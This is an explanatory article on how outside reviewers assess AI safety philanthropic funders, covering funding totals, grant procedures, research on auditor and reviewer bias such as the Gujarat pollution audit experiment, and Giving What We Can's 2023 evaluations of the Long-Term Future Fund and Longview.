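# Outside Review and Criticism of AI Safety Funders

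## Who funds AI safety, and what makes a review independent

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of human control. It includes technical research, policy work and training people for both. A small number of funders provide most of the philanthropic money for it, and several of the largest came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Their decisions affect which organisations grow and which lines of research are staffed. Outsiders have tried to judge those decisions, sometimes by invitation and sometimes unasked. An external review is an assessment of a funder's grants or reasoning by someone who is not on its staff. Its value depends on how much the reviewer knows and how freely they can say it, but many of the people who know the grants best depend on the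 funders for money or work.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to advise many more donors and had turned its programme areas into funds that others could contribute to.

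Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest public tally of AI safety funding. Manifund is a platform where donors fund projects in public view. The figures below come from the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition and exclude each funder's spending on other causes.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409M | $1B |
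| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish pooled fund | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds modelled on SFF's, announced in July 2026 | $0 | $45M |
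| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | not given | about $10M |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M |
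| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until its closure in August 2026 | $1.2M | $4M |

The bulletin's author calls many of these numbers best guesses, and some are very uncertain. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation relies on a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's expected total has fallen from about $350 million in the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* to $200 million now. For the July figure, the author doubled the rise in a running total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in June. The current figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The estimate for Coefficient Giving can be checked against the funder's own figures. In Coefficient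 Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking put commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026. Manifund calculated $409 million for 2025 by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds.

Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The author thinks this overlap is too small to change the broad picture. Without adjustment, the columns total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving supplies 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total.

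Funding may be less spread out than it appears, since funders in separate rows can share donors. Moskovitz is paying for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying for the rest. Both men are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2023 that about 40 percent of its money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, and that it was trying to become less dependent. Open Philanthropy also gave Longview early operating support. A researcher who falls out with one of these funders may therefore find that the next one is funded by the same donor.

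### How a grant gets approved

Most grants begin with one person's judgement. In the procedure Open Philanthropy described, an investigator, often the programme officer for the field, started with a one-hour call instead of an application form. The investigator then spent one to three months working out a proposal with the prospective grantee and sent a written case to senior leadership, who commonly decided within two weeks. Partner foundations ran the legal checks and made the payments. They went ahead with more than 99.5 percent of over 3,500 recommended grants. Afterwards, the investigator checked in with the grantee about every six months, usually instead of requiring a formal report.

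Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* sets out a rule that let programme officers put up to 40 percent of their grantmaking into projects that senior staff did not yet find persuasive but could imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10 percent could go to projects that did not meet even that standard. The process has since become quicker. By September 2026, a typical grant in the AI and biosecurity programmes needed active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

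Some funders score applications. At the LTFF in 2023, a principal investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was then 2.9, up from an earlier range of 2.0 to 2.5. The scores were rough, because managers mostly considered whether an application would pass and took less care in scoring those far above or below the threshold. SFF spreads the judgement across several part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026.

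Open Philanthropy also has a high tolerance for failure. In 2016 it said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value, which is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added together, was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* values $1 million that will certainly prevent 500 deaths the same as $1 million with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, since both prevent an expected 500 deaths. A few large successes then have to justify the rest of the portfolio, meaning all the grants a funder has made in a field, judged together. The funder points to precedents such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution. But these successes were picked out afterwards, so they don't show how many similar bets failed.

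### Why results seldom settle the matter

A record of hits and misses can be weak evidence of a funder's skill. Suppose one funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10 percent chance of great success, and a worse funder makes 20 with a 5 percent chance each. The better funder has about a 12 percent chance of no successes and a 27 percent chance of exactly one. For the worse funder, those chances are about 36 percent and 38 percent. A reviewer who counted one success in 20 could barely tell the two funders apart, even if everyone agreed on what counted as a success and could see it immediately.

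Neither condition holds in AI safety. Effects can take years to show. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger gives the example of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. A reviewer in 2020 would have had almost no evidence of its effects. The 80 percent figure also comes from the grantee and measures employment, not reduced risk. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that gives someone a personal or organisational reason to prefer one verdict. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small.

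Funders also lack an agreed measure of success. When it took its new name, Coefficient Giving conceded that philanthropy has no single metric and poor feedback loops, since bad choices don't force a foundation to close the way losses eventually force a company to. When the aim is to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, its staff rely on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison because they learn less from a formal cost-effectiveness estimate for a single grant.

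The hardest problem is that experts can disagree about whether a grant helped or harmed. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or raise it by favouring AI development in less careful countries. He was also unsure whether faster AI progress would be good or bad. Berger and Oehlsen also mention two papers from groups the funder had supported, with conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

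The comparison with venture capital that funders often use to explain their tolerance for failure doesn't fit here, because an investor can lose no more than the stake. The discussion around *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that applies venture-capital ideas to giving, includes the objection that a grant can have negative value, for instance by intensifying competition among AI laboratories. Some grantmakers accept this. In *Our grantmaking process*, the managers of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off from the LTFF, commit to screening out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm, and name faster AI progress as a particular worry. A reviewer of a portfolio must therefore judge whether each large effect is good or bad, as well as how large it is, and can seldom tell either from the results. The reviewer has to assess the quality of the funder's reasoning instead,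 so the reliability of the review depends on the reviewer's own judgment.

### Kinds of outside review

A commissioned evaluation is an external review that the funder requests and pays for. In a cooperative evaluation, another organisation does the assessing and the funder supplies documents and answers, regardless of who pays. The two overlap, since a funder that commissions a study will usually share some of its files. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which recommends funds to donors, carries out cooperative evaluations of the grantmakers behind them. It cannot keep up with every change, and in *Effective Altruism Funds*, its entry for the Transformative AI Fund, GWWC acknowledges that it has not yet evaluated the fund.

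A criticism contest is an open call that awards prizes for the best critical writing. The organiser chooses the judges and the prizes but not the entrants. Contests encourage red-teaming, which means searching for the strongest case against a plan, argument or decision. A funder can also hire someone to do this privately.

The remaining two kinds of review don't need the funder's permission. In an audit from public records, an outsider uses grant databases, tax filings and grantees' publications to work out where the money went and what it achieved. A press investigation also draws on interviews and leaked documents, and the journalist answers to an editor and to readers outside the field.

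### Six questions about independence

A reviewer is more independent the more freely they can reach and publish an unwelcome verdict without losing money, access or standing. Six questions help test this, each with an invented example.

1. Who chose the reviewer? A fund interviews three candidates about how they would assess it and hires the one who sounded friendliest.
2. Who pays? A foundation pays a consultant half the fee at the start and the other half once its staff accept the final report.
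3. What may the reviewer see? A fund hands over its notes on 20 approved grants and none on the applications it turned down, so the reviewer cannot tell whether it chose well.
4. Who controls publication? A contract lets the foundation read the draft first and decide whether anyone else ever will.
5. What future money or jobs does the reviewer need from the funder? In January a foundation asks for frank criticism from a researcher whose institute comes up for renewal in March.
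6. Does the reviewer share the funder's premises? An economist who takes no money from a fund checks every grant with care, but agrees with its staff that AI may soon end civilisation and never asks whether that is true.

Payment is the easiest of these six to notice, and experiments have found that how auditors are paid changes what they report. But a reviewer who does well on one of the six often does badly on another.

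An unpaid outsider working from public records chooses the task, owes the funder nothing and can publish freely, but has limited information. Coefficient Giving's public grants database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, according to Manifund, and more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research. The LTFF's database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while a payout chart from the same organisation shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The reasoning behind listed grants is often missing, since Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant years ago. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Funders have respectable reasons for such discretion, but it leaves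 the outsider guessing at their reasoning, which is the part of the decision that most needs checking.

An invited reviewer sees more of a funder's work than an uninvited one, but also has more to lose by criticising it. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's grant process formed a panel of nine outside organisations and asked them for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose merits were in dispute. The panel's advice is not binding. One of its four publicly named members is FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists SFF among the group's principal supporters, along with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI was therefore judging proposals for a funder that helps to pay its staff, though nothing suggests that it softened an opinion. An organisation with no such tie would probably have known the applicants less well.

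Jobs create the same pressure, though less visibly. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, so many of the people able to criticise its grants may also want to work there. People also leave Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, one of its longest-serving strategists, left in 2025 and now sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme with JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF.

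The funders have an answer to part of this. Open Philanthropy gave its early grantees considerable freedom and, as Berger and Oehlsen stress, knowingly funded people who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies. On this view, taking the money does not commit anyone to the funder's opinions. That fairly answers the concern that grantees must share the funder's premises, but it answers the concern about financial dependence less well. A grantee has little to lose by disputing a funder's theory of AI risk in a published paper, but may still hesitate to write that the same funder wasted $20 million on a rival group.

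Rejecting a funder's premises also limits how useful a critic's review can be. A critic who thinks catastrophic AI risk is imaginary can ask whether the risk is real, a question insiders skip, but will rate nearly every grant at zero. Those ratings don't help a donor who believes in the risk tell which grants were better than others.

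## Experiments on paid auditors and assigned critics

The controlled evidence on whether dependence distorts a review comes from outside AI safety funding, in studies of pollution audits, accountants, laboratory volunteers and reviewers of medical research grants. The closest match is a field experiment in India, where the companies under review chose and paid their own reviewers, as a funder does when it commissions an evaluation.

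### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

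*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if factories lost control of the auditing arrangement. The researchers already had reason to distrust the arrangement, because factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

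The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

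Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit but the re-check found one above it. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit, and 73 percent as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

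Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the drop was not just a result of better auditors volunteering for the new system.

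Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, though they had good reason to think the high readings were real.

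According to 3ie, which helped to fund the study, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and cited the findings in the revised version of January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors, because the changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the individual changes would have worked alone. Auditors whom nobody checked could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing figures. A factory that still chose its auditor could have picked a lenient one even if a central pool paid. The accuracy bonus probably added something, since reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when it began, but that comparison is over time and not randomised.

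In terms of the six questions on independence, the Gujarat reform changed who chose the reviewer and who paid, and it removed the hope of being rehired by the same client. It also added a check on the reviewer's work. A foundation that pays its consultant through a neutral intermediary but still picks the consultant has copied only one of these changes, and the Gujarat experiment provides no evidence that this change works by itself.

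The re-checks would be the hardest part to reproduce. A second team can measure a factory's waste water ten days later and find out whether the first team lied, but no team can measure whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. A funder could hire two reviewers to read the same files separately, but if they disagreed, it would have no right answer to check them against. The audits also went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas most readers of a grant evaluation can at most give their money elsewhere. I therefore expect the direction of the Gujarat result to carry over to reviews of funders, but not its size.

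### Bias that people fail to notice

The auditors in Gujarat must often have known that their figures were false, but grant reviewers mostly give opinions, which can favour a client without the reviewer lying. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) looked for this kind of bias in three experiments, in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

The first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each read five invented cases in which a company had treated an item in its accounts in a debatable way. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but no real client or fee was involved. The participants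 also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

In the second experiment, 112 volunteers played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents advising them. Everyone read the same file. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's.

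These private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains, or whatever future business the client chose to give them. A third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients, which made no significant difference either. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, so both could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results suggest that taking someone's side can be enough to bias a judgement, even for a person on a flat fee who is trying to be fair.

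That makes the results relevant to reviewers whom a funder does not pay. A former employee who spent years defending a foundation's strategy may find it hard to assess that strategy afresh, even with a sincere effort. Better incentives also have limits, because paying for accuracy may deter an auditor from inventing a number but will not correct a bias the auditor cannot see. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the allegiance may be the only remedy, which would be difficult in so small a field.

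### Whether declaring a conflict cures it

Disclosure is a common and cheaper remedy. Berger mentioned his wife's job when he praised MATS, and GWWC declares its ties to the funds it evaluates. These disclosures are meant to help readers discount the advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. People guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. People who knew their adviser gained from high guesses still did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Advisers who had disclosed their interest felt freer to exaggerate, and they had a reason to because they expected their figures to be discounted. Their 2011 paper, *When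 Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both motives more closely.

The coin-jar experiment leaves out much of what restrains professionals, such as the risk of being found out. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point applies well to grant reviews, where a biased reviewer is more likely to be sincere than lying.

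Conflicts are still worth disclosing, because readers cannot discount for a tie they don't know about. But a one-sentence disclosure leaves them guessing how much to discount, and it doesn't remove the bias.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Red-teaming assigns someone to argue against a reviewer, without trying to reduce the reviewer's bias. Psychologists have compared people assigned this role, traditionally called devil's advocates, with people who really disagree.

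Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with what she believed were three other people. In fact, the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the award should be low. In some sessions the third argued for a high award, and was presented either as sincere or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. The arguments were word for word the same, so any difference in how the participant then thought about the case had to come from whether she believed the dissenter meant them.

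*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that sincere dissenters did more than devil's advocates to improve the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. In an earlier study, devil's advocates had mainly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. In the 2001 experiment, sincere dissenters did better even than devil's advocates who were known to believe the position they had been assigned, so being given the role seems to have weakened the argument's effect on listeners.

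Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, is more favorable to assigned critics. Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two methods of criticism by giving 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish.

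These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. A foundation is probably better off asking a staff member to attack a proposed grant than asking nobody, but worse off than if it listened to a colleague who thinks the grant is a mistake. A foundation that pays for criticism should look for people who already disagree. Even then, its staff may take a commissioned objection less seriously than the same objection made unprompted.

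The experiments are weaker evidence about written reviews, because they tested how people think after hearing a dissenter, and sincerity matters a good deal in that setting. If a hired critic finds an arithmetic error in a cost-effectiveness model, the error is there whether or not the critic cares about it. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that depend on judgement, such as the claim that a whole research agenda is misguided.

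### Whether independent experts would agree

Competent reviewers with no conflicts of interest may still disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Applications*, recreated the US National Institutes of Health's process for assessing research proposals. They had 43 reviewers rate and criticise 25 real applications and found essentially no agreement about their quality, in either the scores or the written comments. An application's score depended more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given set of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

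The applications had all eventually won funding, so the reviewers were trying to rank good proposals against one another. They would presumably have agreed more if some of the proposals had been hopeless. But funders face the same difficulty with the grants worth arguing about, and AI safety has less settled standards than medical research. Someone reviewing a whole portfolio can average out some of the noise across many grants, but this doesn't help when the disagreement is about a premise that affects every grant, such as whether it is wise to fund research inside AI companies.

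A single review by an independent expert, whether harsh or glowing, is therefore weaker evidence than it may look. Independence removes a reason to favor one side, but honest experts still disagree with each other.

### How far a verdict should move a reader

In a hypothetical example, a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a funder's portfolio is good. An independent reviewer praises 80 percent of good portfolios and 30 percent of bad ones, while a dependent reviewer praises 95 percent of good portfolios and 80 percent of bad ones. Because good and bad portfolios are equally likely at the start, the chance that a praised portfolio is good equals the praise rate for good portfolios divided by the sum of the two praise rates. That is 80 / (80 + 30), or about 73 percent, for the independent reviewer and 95 / (95 + 80), or about 54 percent, for the dependent one. The same calculation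 with the rates of unfavourable reviews gives the chance that a criticised portfolio is good.

| | Independent reviewer | Dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Praises a good portfolio | 80% | 95% |
| Praises a bad portfolio | 30% | 80% |
| Chance the portfolio is good after praise | 73% | 54% |
| Chance the portfolio is good after blame | 22% | 20% |

Praise from the dependent reviewer should barely change the donor's opinion of a portfolio, because the reviewer would probably have praised a bad one too. Criticism from the dependent reviewer should change the donor's opinion about as much as criticism from the independent one. But the dependent reviewer criticises only one portfolio in eight, while the independent reviewer criticises nearly half, so the dependent reviewer lets most of the bad portfolios pass.

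It would take six favourable reviews from dependent reviewers, with unrelated errors, to move the donor as far as one favourable independent review. Reviewers who rely on the same funder are unlikely to make unrelated errors, so even six might not be enough. Even two independent reviewers would disagree about the same portfolio 37 percent of the time at the rates in the example, and a split verdict would leave the donor's estimate at 43 percent, close to where it started.

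The Gujarat figures allow a similar calculation with real data. Under the old system, re-checks found about 56 percent of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 84 percent. Even if the auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, a favourable audit raised the chance that the true reading was within the limit from 56 percent to no more than 66 percent, so the regulator had good reason to treat its reviews of the audits as a formality.

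The pattern reverses when the reviewer is hostile. Suppose a rejected applicant praises 20 percent of good portfolios and 5 percent of bad ones, and criticizes the rest. If a donor initially thinks a portfolio is 50 percent likely to be good, the applicant's criticism lowers that estimate only to 46 percent, while praise raises it to 80 percent. In each case, the donor needs to know how often the reviewer would have given the same verdict if the opposite were true. Nobody publishes that rate, but a reviewer's past verdicts can help the donor estimate it, especially verdicts against a funder whose money or goodwill the reviewer needed.

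## Evaluations carried out with the funder's cooperation

The best-documented cooperative evaluations of AI safety funders are two that GWWC published in November 2023. They covered the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's public fund, which changed its name that month from the Longtermism Fund to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Both funds made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and the LTFF did more on AI. GWWC wanted to know which funds to recommend to donors and needed recipients for its own Risks and Resilience Fund, which it launched the same month.

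### How GWWC chose and examined the funds

Giving What We Can (GWWC) decided to evaluate two grantmakers in each cause area so that it could compare them where possible. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* explains that GWWC favoured grantmakers that its donors already supported, that it had relied on before, or that other fundraisers wanted it to examine. Its donors were giving more to the LTFF than to any other fund in this area. GWWC chose Longview partly because of a survey that asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they might start to rely on after a favourable review. Six of the 16 named Longview, according to GWWC's *Evaluation report* on Longview (Townsend, 2023). Because of the limit of two, GWWC left out Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which it hoped to evaluate in 2024.

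Each evaluation had four steps. GWWC began with a standard list of questions, which it also used to request documents. It used the answers to identify a few "cruxes", the questions that would decide whether to rely on the grantmaker. For an animal welfare fund, one crux was whether the fund's way of grading applications tracked how much good an extra dollar would do. GWWC then showed the cruxes to the grantmaker and sometimes changed them in response to its feedback. Finally, GWWC investigated the cruxes, asking further questions and sharing its provisional views, until it felt able to justify a decision.

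Showing the fund the cruxes is a sensible way to catch misunderstandings early, because an outsider's first questions often rest on a wrong idea of how the fund works. But it also gives the fund some say over what the review asks, which makes the review less independent.

GWWC also spent only about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. The LTFF made 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, according to a departing manager's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Ten eight-hour days would have allowed about 18 minutes per grant, so GWWC could only review a sample. Its two researchers had some experience of grantmaking in this field but no deep expertise, and they regretted not asking outside experts for comments until they had a draft.

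### What Longview let GWWC see

GWWC saw a good deal of material that was not available to the public. For several of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants, it read almost all of Longview's internal case for the grant. For the rest, it read what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some points that staff had considered. It also had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or grant investigations, along with Longview's internal guide to the process, questionnaires for grantees and annotated list of advisers. In some files, Longview had anonymised key considerations because they were sensitive.

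GWWC looked beyond the public fund because many of the fund's grants went to projects that someone else, such as a wealthy donor Longview advises, would have paid for anyway. In those cases, a donation to the fund mostly frees up money for Longview's other grants, so a donor needs to know whether those grants are good.

The main gap was in rejections, since Townsend saw only one grant that Longview had thoroughly considered and then not funded. GWWC could therefore judge how well Longview argued for its choices, but had little evidence on whether it turned down the right projects. If Longview also chose which six cases to share, the sample probably made its grantmaking look better than it was.

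Townsend describes two grants in some detail without naming them. The Emerging Challenges Fund made the first, in a technical field, after another funder referred the project. Longview consulted the project's previous funder and two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best-qualified people it could have asked. It made part of the money conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. The review therefore checked that the argument was coherent, which it could have been even if the premises were wrong.

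GWWC could test the second grant better because Longview had made it several years earlier, to an organisation GWWC knew, and had written down forecasts of what the grantee would achieve. Longview had not checked those forecasts thoroughly in its follow-up documents, so GWWC checked them against public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them. This counts in Longview's favour, but it is the only outcome in the report that the evaluators checked for themselves in this way, and a grantee can meet its targets without reducing any risk. Townsend noticed that the file included praise for the track records of the people involved and nothing negative about them.

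Other files were less detailed. Longview's staff made forecasts for only some grants, and checked them only when a grant came up for renewal. At least one file barely explained the size of the grant. Longview also had no common measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed threshold for funding, whereas the LTFF had both. When GWWC raised this, Longview replied that it made few enough grants to rank them against one another, and that maintaining a threshold would take time away from investigating them. GWWC accepted that this might be right. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody who disagreed with it had the same opportunity to persuade GWWC.

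### Two recommendations and no ranking

GWWC recommended both funds. It concluded that Longview had solid processes that generally worked as intended, and that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. It found no justifiable reason to prefer giving an extra dollar to one over the other, so it planned to split the Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them until its next evaluation. It also described differences between the two that might help donors choose.

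| | LTFF | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recipients | Individuals and small or new projects | Larger organisations |
| Grants | Many small ones, with less time for each | Fewer and larger, with more time for each |
| Would the project otherwise go unfunded? | More likely | Less likely |
| GWWC's view of its processes | More room for improvement | Less room for improvement |
| Published reasoning | Less of it, but more even-handed | More of it, but without the case against each grant |

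GWWC's main criticisms of the LTFF were that it should record more, better and more diverse reasoning for its grants, and that it should answer applicants faster. GWWC attributed both problems to the fund's struggle to keep up with a surge in applications. The fund's departing manager also wrote that it had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to the 263 mentioned above. The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, and a few applicants waited a very long time. The manager saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had fallen.

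The criticism of recorded reasoning is more serious for anyone who wants to evaluate the fund later, because a reviewer can judge a decision fairly only from notes made before the result was known. Later write-ups are a poor substitute. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) describes a few grants to help donors decide whether to give. Zhang wrote the descriptions and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed them, so they are partly a colleague's reconstruction. Another 13 grantees, who had received a total of $529,819, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly.

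A recommendation from Giving What We Can (GWWC) is more informative to donors if GWWC doesn't give one to every organisation it evaluates. In its 2023 round, GWWC began six evaluations, finished five, and chose to rely on four of those five organisations. The exception was Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal welfare charities and makes grants. ACE thanked GWWC for the feedback, but would have liked more time and a chance to submit supporting material on more than three of its recommended charities. A reader who had expected GWWC to approve EA organisations automatically commented on its announcement that he had been wrong.

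So GWWC was willing to publish an unwelcome verdict about an organisation close to it. But it judged funds partly by comparing them with each other. It thought ACE's grant programme did slightly worse than another animal welfare fund, and might have recommended the programme if that fund had not existed. For catastrophic risks, GWWC had examined two funds, could not rank them and had not examined a third, so it could not reject either for being worse than another fund. It also recommended both because it knew of no clearly better alternative, which was easier to say before it had looked at Founders Pledge.

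The LTFF and Longview's fund were also harder to fault because of their subject matter. When GWWC later evaluated Founders Pledge's global health fund, it found errors and poorly justified inputs in some of the calculations meant to show that grants cleared a numerical bar, and it did not fully recommend the fund. The LTFF and Longview offered far fewer calculations of that kind, so an evaluator had fewer errors to find. A funder that quantifies its reasoning can therefore look worse than one that doesn't, even if its grants are better.

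Some donors did not realise how much these evaluations differed from those in global health. One complained that GWWC's presentation had led him to think the LTFF was comparable to GiveWell, which recommends health charities after detailed study of trials and costs. The reports' author, who had by then left GWWC, replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good given their own worldview, which might not mean choosing the most thoroughly vetted fund. The aim is coherent, but a donor who sees the same "top-rated" label on both kinds of fund could easily miss the difference in vetting.

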